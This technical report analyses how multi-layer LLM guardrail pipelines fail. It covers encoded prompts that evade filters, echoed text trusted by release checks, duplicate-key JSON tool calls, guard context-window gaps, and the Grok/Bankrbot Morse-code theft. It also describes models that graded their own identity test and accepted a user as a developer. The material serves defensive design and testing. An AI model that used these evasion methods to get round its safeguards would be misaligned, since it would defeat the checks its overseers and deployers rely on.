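# Protocol confusion in multi-layer LLM guardrails: encoded prompts, echoed text and self-validation

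## What guardrail layers do and how repeated text comes to be trusted

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and agents (programs in which the model also takes actions, such as running code or sending a payment). Many of these applications check the text that passes between the user and the model in both directions. This sequence of checks is called a guardrail pipeline, and the model it protects, which does the user's task, is called the target model.

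Designers stack several checks because each one misses something, but the layers must then interpret the text that passes between them consistently. This report uses "protocol confusion" as a descriptive term, not an established name, for cases where two layers differ on what a text says, who wrote it or whether anything has checked it. The term borrows from networking, where a protocol is the set of rules that lets two machines read a message the same way. The nearest term in the literature on language models is "trust inheritance", from *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a catalogue of 41 risk patterns in model pipelines. It describes later components accepting the output of earlier ones without checking it themselves. Protocol confusion is broader because it also includes differences over content and authorship.

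### The layers in order

The first layer is an input filter, which examines the user's message before the target model receives it, then blocks the message, passes it on or rewrites it. The simplest filters search for forbidden words. A more elaborate kind is a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Rewriting is less common, but *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) proposes that the input layer rephrase prompts to break up structures that an attacker has planted in them.

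The next layer is the system instructions, which the application's developer writes and places ahead of the user's message to tell the model what the application is for and what to decline. They are a layer only in a loose sense, because they work only as far as the model follows them.

The third layer is the target model's own training to refuse. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, describe two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model learns to criticise its own outputs against a written set of principles. Both methods build the behaviour into the model, so engineers cannot edit it as they would a rule.

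An output filter examines the model's response. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju distinguish filters that check the complete response from filters that check the text as it appears and can stop it early. Some systems also send a bad response back for another attempt. The guard around *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, filters inputs and outputs independently and can send an answer that fails a rule back to the model for repair. It then validates the repaired answer before the user receives it.

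Agents need another layer that checks tool calls, because an action can do damage even when no harmful text reaches a reader. Current toolkits bundle this check with the others. According to *guardscope* (2026), NeMo Guardrails offers input moderation, output moderation and execution checks, while LlamaFirewall detects attempts to get round the rules, compares the agent's behaviour with its stated goal, and scans the code the agent writes.

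Some figures show how these layers divide the work. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the target model on its own answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in a standard test set called AdvBench. With a safety scorer named Jev in front of it, it answered 2. Jev had stopped 517 at the input, so the model's training to refuse had almost nothing left to do. (There was a price: Jev also blocked 24 harmless prompts from a second test set.)

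Another setup in the same work also checked some of the model's replies. A very high input score blocked the request, an intermediate score sent the reply to a second Jev check, and a low score let the reply go out without that check. This saves money and is sensible when the input scores are accurate. But if the scorer gives a low score to a message it cannot interpret, the reply skips the only later check that might have caught the mistake.

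### Roles and encodings

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text. Markers divide the text into parts and give each part a role: system, user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. Designers usually want these roles to determine priority, so that the model follows system instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in a web page or document.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models keep to this order when instructions conflict, uses the example of a permission checker to show that rank is not a property of the channel. If the system tells the assistant to obey an authenticated checker, the checker's verdict counts because the system has delegated authority to it. A document that claims to contain such a verdict has no authority, even if it also arrives through a tool. The same reasoning applies to the assistant role. At best, the role label records which component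 produced the text last, not whether the text is true or safe, or whether anyone has tested it.

An encoding reversibly changes the characters of a text while keeping its content. ROT-13, a simple example, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "heron" becomes "ureba". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT-13 again turns "ureba" back into "heron". A person who knows ROT-13 can recover the text, but a program that searches for "heron" will miss the encoded word.

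Language models can often undo such encodings without any special tool. Invent with Python (2026) printed the working of a model that deciphered a harmless ROT-13 message letter by letter. The message asked the model to call the sender Christopher, and the model drafted a reply that did so, although nobody had told it in plain text to follow the decoded message. In *LLM Prompt Obfuscation*, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, names ROT-13 and Base64 as encodings that may carry text past a guardrail. Base64 rewrites data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

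### A pipeline that forbids the word "heron"

Suppose that an application must not discuss herons, and that its developers have built three layers to enforce this.

The input filter blocks any message that contains the word "heron". The target model then restates the request in plain English before answering, a step the developers added because rephrasing tidies up odd input. Finally, a release check searches text from users and tools for the forbidden word but lets assistant text through without a search. The developers reasoned that the assistant only works on messages the input filter has cleared, so a second search was unnecessary.

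A user now asks about "the ureba".

| Layer | What it receives | What it concludes | Why the conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A user message about "the ureba" | The message is about something permitted | The filter searched for a string of letters. The absence of the string does not establish the absence of the subject. |
| Target model | The same message, after the filter has passed it | The request is in order and needs only a clear restatement: "The user asks about the heron" | The filter cleared "ureba". The model has decoded the word, and decoding a word is not a judgement that the word is allowed. |
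| Release check | "The user asks about the heron", in the assistant role | The text has already passed a check | No layer has ever searched this sentence. The label shows where the sentence came from and nothing else. |

The model's restatement is an echo, a repetition of text that someone else supplied. This echo does harm because it also translates the text, so the forbidden word first appears in readable form at the one point where nothing checks for it. When the release check accepts the sentence, the result is self-validation, in which the pipeline treats the model's own output as evidence that the output, or the input behind it, is safe.

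Older software has a version of this problem. A program checks a file, someone swaps it for another, and the program opens the replacement. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and Schwarz applies the phrase to text that a model decodes after the filter has checked it.

### The reading error and the trust error

The heron pipeline failed in two separable ways. The filter and the model read different content in the same message (the reading error), and the release check then treated repetition as approval (the trust error).

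Removing the exemption for assistant text isolates the reading error. The release check now searches everything, finds "heron" in the restatement and stops it. The filter and the model still read the message differently, but the difference does no harm here. It does harm if the model skips the restatement and answers that the birds stand about a metre tall and eat fish, because the release check still searches everything but finds no forbidden word. The user has then had a conversation about herons even though nothing was echoed and no layer trusted another.

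Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the filters on several well-known commercial chatbots let through enciphered requests that the models behind them could read. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter for encoded text, motivated by the same mismatch between what filters and models can read.

In August and September 2025, Schwarz sent a harmless sentence in Base64 to three commercial models, 100 times each. Each model decoded it in 99 or 100 of the 100 runs. Whether they went beyond decoding depended on how the prompt presented the string. They did so in 8 to 35 runs out of 100 under one framing, and in none of 300 under another. A designer should therefore assume that the target model can read a common encoding, but not that it will always act on what it reads. It is less clear how often a given filter would have missed the string, because Schwarz put no separate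 filter in front of the models. His measurements are also about a year old.

The reading error can also occur without an encoding. *ChannelGuard* (2026) tested a gate that uses a list of phrases, among other signals, and applies the same rule at six points in a pipeline of several models. The gate sharply reduced direct attacks on two of the models but left reworded ones largely unaffected. A check that depends on wording and a model that responds to meaning can interpret the same ordinary English differently. Six copies of one rule also tend to miss the same texts, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how many independent readings a text gets.

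The trust error can occur without any encoding. Suppose the user types "heron" in plain text and the filter, instead of blocking the message, attaches a note that the reply needs review. The model then restates the request. Because the restated text carries the assistant label, the release check exempts it and ignores the filter's correct warning, even though every layer has processed the same word.

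Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, found a related error in which the model supplied all the evidence itself. They told five models that the user was one of the model's developers, and none accepted the claim on its own. They then asked each model to devise a test to settle the matter. Claude refused, saying it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT set questions but maintained that good answers could show knowledge but not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote a test, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer. The only thing added to the conversation in the meantime was text that the researchers had prepared from public information about the models and general engineering knowledge.

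The three models certified a person's identity rather than the safety of a text, but the process is circular in the same way, because the model writes the test, grades it and then relies on the grade. The study is small and describes single conversations, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Software trust and model trust

The trust error can sit in two different places, and a designer who looks in only one of them may repair the wrong thing.

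Software trust is a rule in the application's code, such as the line in the heron pipeline that exempts assistant text from the search. The rule doesn't depend on the model, so it would let the restated sentence through even if a person had typed it into the assistant's slot.

Model trust is a model's tendency to accept text that looks like its own. It can't be seen in the code, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that models infer who wrote a text from its style rather than its label, which it calls role confusion. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) finds that models' predictions about what comes next are measurably more certain when they generated the text themselves. This shows that a model can register a text's origin without any label, though it doesn't show that the model approves of the text.

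The closest documented case to the heron example involves trust between two programs. In May 2026 Grok, xAI's chatbot, decoded a Morse message in a public reply on X, and a payment bot called Bankrbot carried out the transfer spelled out in the reply. The transfer was worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), whose summary is marked "AI generated". The original post had disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it for *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, so the details of the encoding come from what other people wrote about it.

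This case involves both encoding and echo, but the match is not exact. Bankrbot mistook a stranger's command for Grok's own because it came from Grok's account, rather than skipping a check because an earlier filter had cleared the text.

Bankr, the service behind the bot, had once refused to process Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that its developers did not carry the block over into the latest version of the agent. They restored it after the theft, and one of them said that 80% of the money had already been returned. The fix did not require retraining Grok, which had only translated a message, as people often ask chatbots to do.

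In a second case from the same year, the security company Adversa AI (2026) reported that when a model decrypts hidden instructions in its own code-execution environment, it treats the result as more trustworthy than other text. The company could still reproduce the effect against Grok on 19 August 2026, but its success against Google's Gemini had fallen sharply since June. It has responsibly withheld the working examples, but outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the models really trust such text more or simply fail to recognise it as an attack.

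The two kinds of trust need different repairs. A developer can change a software rule so that the release check always searches assistant text, and write a test that fails if a later rewrite drops the change. No single line of code sets the model's trust, but its developer can try to reduce that trust through training, and an application's developer can design the system so that nothing important depends on the model's opinion. Abbas and Xu recommend the latter for identity, which they say must always come from a component outside the model. In their tests, Qwen and Mistral replied, when asked, that the "verified" label had given the user no new permissions. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is the models' own account, from conversations that involved no tools.

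Fixing one kind of trust can leave the other in place. Suppose the developers of the heron pipeline delete the exemption for assistant text, then have the target model do the release check by asking it whether its own restatement is acceptable. The code no longer skips anything, but the verdict now depends on how the model judges a sentence it has just written.

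## Mapping what each layer reads and what it takes for granted

Anyone who had written down what text each layer of the heron pipeline receives could have spotted its faults before a user did. The same inventory is a good first step for any pipeline, whether the reader is designing it or judging someone else's. For every layer, it records:

- the exact form of the text (characters as the user typed them, decoded text, a parsed object, words extracted from an image)
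- how much of the text the layer reads, and what happens to the rest
- the claimed author
- the decision the layer makes
- which later layer relies on that decision

The best source for these entries is a log, which developers can make by sending a few ordinary messages through the pipeline and saving the text as it enters each layer. Design documents are less reliable because they tend to leave out components that alter the text on the way. For example, an architecture diagram might use a single arrow for the path of a tool call, the message in which a model names a tool and supplies its arguments. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) traces the steps along that path. The provider's software turns the model's text into a structured object, a gateway may translate that object into another provider's format, and the developer's own libraries parse it again before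 the guard and the tool each read it.

Suppose that a shop selling garden ponds runs a customer-service assistant. The assistant retrieves passages from the shop's help pages and has one tool, which refunds an order. The shop forbids any discussion of herons, refunds above £50, and refunds on another customer's order. Its inventory might look like this. (A token is the unit of text that a model processes, often a word or part of one.)

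| Layer | Form of the text | How much it reads | Claimed author | Decision | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard model | The message as typed | The first 512 tokens | Customer | Allow or block | Target model |
| Document retrieval | Plain text from help pages | The five closest passages | The shop, though some pages carry customer reviews | Which passages are relevant | Target model, which uses them as shop policy |
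| Target model | Instructions, message, passages and earlier turns, joined into one text | All of it | Whoever the role labels name | Answer, decline or request a refund | Refund guard and output filter |
| Refund guard | The refund request, parsed by the guard's library | Order number and amount | Assistant | Approve or deny | Refund service and audit log |
| Refund service | The same request, parsed again by another library | Every field | Assistant, with the guard's approval | Pay the refund | Target model, which informs the customer |
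| Output filter | The reply as plain text | The reply without the question | Assistant | Send or withhold | Customer and conversation store |
| Conversation store | Messages and sent replies | The whole conversation | Customer or assistant | What to keep | Target model at the next turn |

Comparing the rows reveals most of the problems. The input guard approves the customer's message, but the target model also reads retrieved passages, some written by customers, that no layer has screened. The refund guard and the refund service parse the same request with different libraries. The output filter reads the reply without the question, so "Yes, it usually comes at dawn" looks harmless whatever the customer asked about. Sent replies return to the target model at the next turn without another check.

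People belong in the inventory too. If staff must approve large refunds, the approval screen shows them one component's reading of the request. As Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out, that reading may differ from the one the tool acts on.

### One message, two parsers

Web engineers have dealt with this kind of problem since the mid-2000s. Many websites place a front-end server, which filters and routes requests, before a back-end server that processes them. The front end often sends many users' requests over one shared connection, so the two servers must agree on where each request ends. In older versions of HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use, the sender can mark the end either by stating the length in advance or by sending the content in chunks with a marker after the last one.

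If a request uses both methods and they conflict, the front end may follow one and the back end the other. The back end can then mistake the tail of one request for a new request, which the front end never checked. Engineers call the deliberate use of this mismatch HTTP request smuggling. Testing each server alone may miss the fault, because it comes from how the two interact.

Researchers in language-theoretic security generalized from such cases. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar, and recommend that the program check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. They call it a parse tree differential when two programs build different structures from the same input. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz list examples from digital signatures, email senders and website certificates. In the database CouchDB, two parsers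 resolved a repeated field differently, which let users make themselves administrators.

Engineers can prove that two grammars accept the same inputs when the format is simple, but no algorithm can decide this in every case for richer formats. Ordinary English is harder still, because a guard model and a target model have no written grammars to compare. A designer therefore can't guarantee that two models will read a customer's message the same way, but can come much closer with structured messages such as refund requests.

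### Form

Two layers differ on form when they decode the same text into different content. The ROT-13 word in the heron pipeline was one example. Tool calls are easier to study because researchers can compare the decoded values exactly.

Most tool calls use JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The JSON standard recommends but does not require unique names within an object. Suppose a refund request gives the amount twice, first as 20 and then as 900. JavaScript keeps the last value, while some other parsers keep the first. If the refund guard keeps the first and the refund service keeps the last, the guard approves £20, the service pays £900, and the audit log records £20, even though every component has followed its own documentation.

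Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave identical inputs to twelve configurations of JSON parsers. They also tested five validators, which check messages against a schema (a written description of a tool's fields). In 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, the two parsers gave different results for at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or disguised names. They also compared two official software kits for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The kits handled all 22 of those inputs the same way. Another 22 inputs tested how parsers handle types of value, and on 21 of these, one kit accepted the input and the other rejected it.

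Some disagreements between components arise without an attacker. Five of six commercial models left out an optional field in all 40 of their calls to one tool. If one component fills in a default value for that field and another doesn't, they end up with different versions of the same call.

All the JSON parsers identically decoded escapes, which write a character as a code. The gap was between the parsers and filters that search the text before it is decoded, so a designer who tests only parsers against one another would miss it.

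These counts are better evidence of how common disagreement is than of how dangerous it is. By the study's own principle, a disagreement becomes an attack only when a guard's decision depends on it. The pond shop can lose money if its two libraries read the amount differently, but a disagreement over the gift note doesn't change the refund guard's verdict. The inventory should therefore list the fields each decision depends on, and the designer should compare the parsers on those first.

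The danger also depends on who can put the ambiguous text in front of the parsers. Several of the study's attacks assume someone who can rewrite a call between the model provider and the tool. When the researchers instead planted text in documents that ten models read, they saw no model write a repeated or disguised name into the call itself. The models did copy such names into arguments that hold JSON as ordinary text, which some tools parse later. (For seven of the ten, the researchers could see only the parsed call, so a repeated name could have disappeared before they looked.)

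Several plausible repairs failed. Strict schema validation did not help because the harmful calls were valid. Comparing two parsers caught only inputs that those two parsed differently. A third design, in which the guard parsed the call once but forwarded the original text, failed in every scenario because the tool parsed that text again and could get a different value.

The successful repair checks the parsed value that the tool will execute. The software parses the call once, including any JSON inside its arguments, and keeps only the fields in the approved schema. The guard checks the resulting object, and the tool runs the same one. If the guard and the tool run on separate machines, the guard sends the object in a standard (canonical) form with a cryptographic seal, so the tool can detect any change.

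The researchers tried 7,412 crafted inputs. With one pairing of guard and tool, 361 got through with no defence, 352 with schema validation, and 361 when the guard parsed the call but forwarded the original. None got through when the guard and tool shared one parse, which also blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls.

That is strong evidence for the design, with some reservations. The researchers built the attacks and the repair and wrote the guards' policies, although most of the parsers were real products at their normal settings. The repair also requires developers to mark which arguments contain JSON text, and no schema the researchers found does so.

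For a reply in plain English, the nearest equivalent is to check the exact text that the customer will receive, after every rewrite.

### Extent

Even when two layers decode text identically, one may read less of it. A model's context window is the most text it can read at once, and guard models often have small ones because they need to be fast and cheap. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 tokens for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 and 400,000 for GPT-5.1, a possible target model, so the guard's window would hold about 1/780 as many tokens as the target's.

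If a message is longer than a guard's input limit, the guard can read up to the limit and ignore the rest, or it can split the message into segments, score each one and combine the scores, often by taking the highest. Overlapping segments help when a split falls in the middle of a phrase, but they don't capture meaning that depends on passages far apart.

Suppose a customer of the pond shop writes a long email. The first paragraph describes a tall grey bird beside the pond, the next several pages are about a broken pump, and the last line asks what "it" likes to eat. No single segment contains a question about herons, so the guard scores each one sensibly. The target model reads the whole email, connects the last line to the first paragraph and answers, even though the customer wasn't attempting an attack.

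Zhou and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit this gap, and they report that every attempt got past some guard models. They built their inputs to defeat the guards, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how often guards fail on ordinary long messages.

The inventory should therefore state the size of the guard's window, what the guard does with text beyond that limit, and how it combines scores. The simplest repair is to refuse or shorten any text that exceeds the window, so that the target model never receives more than the guard has read in one piece. This may suit the pond shop, but it would make an assistant that summarises contracts useless. The designers of such an assistant need a guard with a longer window, or they must accept the gap and limit what the model can do.

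Structured messages can have the same problem at any length. The pond shop's refund guard reads only the order number and the amount, while the refund service reads every field. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the published schemas of 5,778 tools and found that every schema accepted fields it did not declare. A guard that checks only the declared fields can therefore approve a request with an extra field, which reaches the tool unless some component removes it. The shared parse removes everything outside the approved schema.

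When a guard checks a model's output also affects how much of it the guard reads. Providers often send output in pieces, and a guard may have to handle a stream that stops early. When the researchers cut a message partway through the number 12, one widely used library closed the message and returned 1. A guard that checked that result would be checking 1 instead of 12. The researchers advise checking arguments only when they are complete.

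### Status

In a disagreement about status, a layer treats unchecked text as checked. This is the trust error in the heron pipeline. Schwarz focuses on this error in *Unvalidated Trust*, arguing that interpretations become permissions as they pass between stages.

His argument begins by contrasting conventional programs, which execute what they receive, with language models, which infer what the user probably wants. The model outputs its inference as ordinary text, such as a decoded message, a summary or a plan, with no record of how much it inferred. If the next stage accepts that text unchecked, a guess about what the user meant determines what the system may do, although nobody decided to grant that permission.

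One of his scenarios involves software that extracts text from images, and the pond shop could suffer a similar failure. Suppose the shop allows refunds above £50 if a manager has agreed. A customer uploads a photograph of a receipt with "refund agreed by manager" written across it. The extraction software transcribes the words correctly, and the target model summarises the case as "a manager has agreed the refund". The refund guard then approves a request that no manager has seen, even though no component has misread anything.

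The evidence for the argument is uneven. Schwarz ran 50 or 100 trials per model in each quantitative experiment, set the scoring rules beforehand and reported the uncertainty in his results. Two of the experiments bear directly on status. In one, the user declared a rule for the rest of the session. Gemini 2.0 Flash treated the rule as binding in every run, a DeepSeek model in 32% of runs, and GPT-4o in none. In the other, three models were asked to correct a text that contained a hidden instruction. They recovered the instruction in 91% to 99% of runs but began to carry it out in only 3% to 29%.

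So a single model can turn an interpretation into action, though how often this happens varies greatly between models. This variation is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that developers can reduce the problem. However, the experiments do not measure what happens between components. They used text-only sessions with no tools, and where a pattern involved an earlier component such as text extraction, Schwarz supplied the text that the component might have produced. He marks nine of the 41 patterns, including unverified trust between components, as not tested experimentally. The defences he recommends have also not been fully tested.

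The claim about whole pipelines is therefore best treated as a well-motivated hypothesis. The theft through Bankrbot shows that one program can act on another's output with costly results, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

A designer can use his checklist without knowing the rate. The designer checks whether text gains authority merely because an earlier component labelled it as internal, whether decoded or corrected text is classified again before any layer acts on it, and whether rules stated in a conversation stay in force without authorisation. The first check reveals the fault in the receipt example, because the only evidence that a manager agreed is the customer's own photograph. The refund guard should look up the agreement in the shop's records.

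### Checks on wording and checks on meaning

The decision column of the inventory should also record whether each check responds to wording or to meaning. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's Four-Checkpoint Framework separates input checks from output checks, then divides each group into literal checks, which look for words and patterns, and intent checks, which assess the purpose of a request or the likely use of an answer.

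The tests used 81 harmful requests selected from four public test sets and rewritten with 13 techniques, each aimed at one of the four checkpoints. This produced 1,104 test cases for each of three models, or 3,312 in total. Every case was a single message with no earlier conversation.

Another model graded each reply from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The researchers divided each grade by 3 and averaged the results, so a reply that refused but gave away some detail counted as a third of a successful attack. The attacks' weighted success rate was 52.7%, compared with 22.6% when only full compliance counted. The weighted scores for each checkpoint are below, and higher scores mean weaker defence.

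| What the rewriting aimed to evade | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Literal checks on input | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Intent checks on input | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Literal checks on output | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Intent checks on output | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the output checkpoints were the weakest. GPT-5 did worst on literal output checks and Claude on intent output checks, while Gemini scored the same on both. But the prompts aimed at output checks also presented the request as legitimate, as those aimed at input intent did. Their higher scores therefore combine the effect of that framing with the effect of targeting the output checks, and the study can't separate the two. Gemini's score rose only six points from input intent to either output checkpoint.

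The large jump on the input side, from attacks that disguise wording to attacks that disguise intent, is easier to interpret. All three models resisted disguised wording about as well as the plain request, often because they detected the disguise and refused. Two of the disguises, character substitution and splitting the request into parts, succeeded slightly less often than the plain request. The models were far worse at resisting readable requests that came with a respectable reason.

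The checkpoints are a way of sorting prompts, and the researchers did not observe four separate filters inside the products. The filtering at every stage may have come from a model's training to refuse. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models under test, but it agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 replies.

For the pond shop, the results mean that a model that can interpret odd spelling may still fail to recognise a forbidden subject under an innocent description. The study did not test separate guard models, so its results are little guide to how the shop's input guard or output filter will perform, and the shop has to test its own.

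## Handling encoded text

A target model can understand an encoded request that a filter misses, because the two depend on different properties of the text. A keyword filter compares characters, so it misses any changed form that isn't on its list. A guard model relies on patterns learned from labelled examples, mostly ordinary sentences. Encoding replaces a request's recognisable words with fragments that rarely appeared in the guard's training data. The target model receives the same fragments, but it is usually larger and can write out the decoding step by step before it answers.

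*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an early explanation, which *Unread or Unenforced* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises as a mismatch between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. General training includes many forms of text, including ciphers, while safety training includes few, so a model can be fluent in a form in which it was never trained to refuse. Target models have since improved. The three that Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tested resisted disguised wording about as well as plain requests. The evidence on separate guard models is less encouraging.

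### How guard models handle encoded prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested two small, openly available guards from 2024, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They used 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first in plain English and then in each of 19 encodings. A short sentence named the encoding but included no instruction to decode anything. The figures here are the number of prompts out of 100 that each guard blocked.

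| Form of the prompt | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve ciphers and character codes | 0 to 2 | not given | 0 | not given |

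The guards gave essentially no protection against the twelve ciphers and codes, which include Base64, ROT-13 and Morse code. The full-width row shows that results for one guard may not apply to another. Compared with plain English, Llama Guard 3 blocked fewer harmful prompts in full-width lettering, though still most of them, and more than twice as many harmless ones. WildGuard blocked nothing in that lettering. False alarms would probably be rarer on ordinary traffic, because the harmless prompts were designed to resemble the harmful ones.

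A guard may pass an encoded prompt because it cannot recover the content, or because it recovers the content and still returns "safe". More training on verdicts can fix only the second failure. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful plain prompts from the numbers a guard computes while processing them, then applied it to encoded prompts. Based on a standard significance test, the probe appeared to recover content from 17 of the 19 encodings in one guard and 12 in the other.

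Most of that result disappeared after controls for prompt length and other shortcuts. The harmful prompts were longer on average than the harmless ones (86 characters against 74), and a probe can use length without decoding anything. With the controls, the result held for three encodings in one guard and four in the other, none of them a true cipher. The strongest evidence is for invisible characters, where the content of 7 or 8 in 100 harmful prompts could be recovered from inside the guard, but the guard still passed them.

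Nobody yet knows which failure occurred with the ciphers. A designer can still use ordinary code to decode Base64 before the guards check it, and both guards block nearly all of these harmful prompts in plain English.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, reached the more hopeful conclusion that nearly every attack technique they tried could be detected by at least one of the filters they tested. One technique enciphers the request and presents it as a programming task. When the target was Mistral-7B, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 3% of those prompts and LlamaGuard flagged 43%, while PromptGuard, which Meta trained on examples of attacks, flagged all of them.

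The two studies are compatible because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a filter may recognise the form of an attack without decoding the request. Such a filter can miss the same request in an unfamiliar form, and it can flag a programmer's harmless question that looks similar. "At least one filter" is also a lenient standard, since a designer has to choose the filters before knowing which attack will come, and each extra filter adds false alarms.

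### Refusing encoded text

The simplest policy is to refuse encoded text that has no evident purpose and ask the sender to write in plain words. This requires a detector for encoded text but no decoder, so it can cover encodings that the designer did not anticipate. One kind of detector measures how improbable a text is under a small language model, and a long run of Base64 is very improbable.

A single enciphered word in an English sentence barely changes the detector's score. The pond shop's customers write many odd words, from Latin plant names to misspelt brands, so the shop could not set the detector strictly enough to catch "ureba" without refusing many customers. The shop can't rely on a general guard model either, because Zhang and colleagues found little evidence that their guards reacted to the mere appearance of an encoding.

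The pond shop can refuse Base64 with little inconvenience to customers, who hardly ever need it to ask about a pump. A coding assistant could not work that way, because programmers constantly paste Base64 in the form of certificates, email attachments and images embedded in web pages. A security analyst may also need help with a suspicious script because someone has encoded it.

An overly broad definition of "encoded" can also exclude legitimate users. Some attackers translate requests into languages that a guard handles poorly, such as Zulu, and researchers have grouped these translations with ciphers. A rule that refuses any text the guard cannot interpret would then refuse ordinary requests from Zulu speakers.

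### Decoding and checking again

Canonicalisation converts text to one standard form before any check runs. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines several such forms. One of them replaces the full-width letters used in East Asian typography with ordinary ones. If the researchers had applied this form first, WildGuard would have received ordinary English letters instead of the full-width text it never blocked.

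The same conversion leaves look-alike letters and many invisible characters unchanged because they can be legitimate. A Cyrillic letter that resembles a Latin one is correct in a Russian word, and Persian and several Indian scripts need invisible characters to control how letters join. A designer should replace or remove these characters only where the surrounding text shows that they do not belong, as with a lone Cyrillic letter inside an English word.

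Ciphers and codes require a decoder as well. The full procedure looks like this:

1. Convert the characters to a standard form.
2. Find stretches of text that could be encoded, and decode them with ordinary code.
3. Keep a decoded version only if it is readable.
4. Check both the original and the decoded version, and block the message if either fails.
5. Repeat on the decoded version, up to a fixed limit.
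6. Send the target model the version that passed the check.

Ordinary code is safer than a language model for decoding because it does not follow instructions in the text it decodes. The readability test is necessary because many innocent strings are also valid Base64. The word "pond", for instance, decodes to three bytes that are not readable text. Short ciphertexts are harder to classify, because ROT-13 turns "green" into "terra", and one word is not enough to determine which the writer meant.

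The last step follows from the work on tool calls, where checking one version and forwarding another left the vulnerability in place. But if a customer asks what a coded message says and the pipeline replaces the code with its plain text, the question no longer makes sense. Sending both versions, with a note that the second is a decoding of the first, avoids this problem.

Decoding helps a great deal when the guard can recognize the harmful request in plain text. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast guard that classifies prompts by numerical representations of their meaning, detected all 100 harmful prompts in a Base64 test when it decoded them first, and 7 when it didn't. Decoding doesn't help when the attacker has rearranged a request in readable words. The same guard caught none of 60 such prompts at its normal threshold. It caught all 60 at a lower, much more sensitive threshold, but lowering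 the threshold normally brings more false alarms.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked on a similar design with Transurban, a toll-road operator that runs a customer assistant. Their software first tries to decode the message as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the message is in Zulu and, if so, uses Google to translate it. Otherwise, it tries each possible alphabet shift until a language detector identifies the result as English. LlamaGuard then checks the resulting text.

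Across ten kinds of attack, LlamaGuard alone stopped 57.65% of the prompts. Adding the decoder raised this by 18.58 percentage points. Fine-tuning the guard on attacks, with no decoder, raised it to 91.67%, and adding the decoder to the fine-tuned guard brought it to 92.09%, a gain of less than half a point. The fact that only three of the ten attacks used ciphers or translation cannot explain why the decoder's gain shrank so much. The fine-tuned guard must already have been catching most of the encoded prompts, either because it had learned to read them or because it had learned what attacks look like. The averages don't show which. The 2,000 safe prompts came from a set of ordinary instructions, so they don't show how often the system would block harmless encoded text.

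The published procedure also treats each message as a single piece, so an English sentence with one enciphered word, such as the question about "the ureba", would probably count as English and go through unchanged. A decoder should examine parts of a message as well as the whole. Designers who copy the translation step would be sending customers' messages to an outside company.

Decode-and-recheck disrupts fewer legitimate uses than refusal, because a certificate or an image passes if the recheck finds nothing forbidden in it. The security analyst may still have trouble, because her encoded script does contain something harmful and the guard has to distinguish her request for an explanation from a harmful one.

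### Limits on depth and size

Someone can encode a text any number of times. A decoder that stops after one round misses text encoded more than once, but one that continues until the output stops changing may never finish. With ROT-13, for instance, each round undoes the one before, so the output keeps alternating between the same two texts.

Repeated decoding also multiplies the work. Suppose a pipeline has five decoders and tries each one on every version it produces. Three rounds produce up to 155 versions of the message (5 + 25 + 125), and six rounds produce up to 19,530. If each version needs a separate call to a guard model, one short message can require more calls than a day's normal traffic. The readability test removes most of these versions, but an attacker can construct text that passes it.

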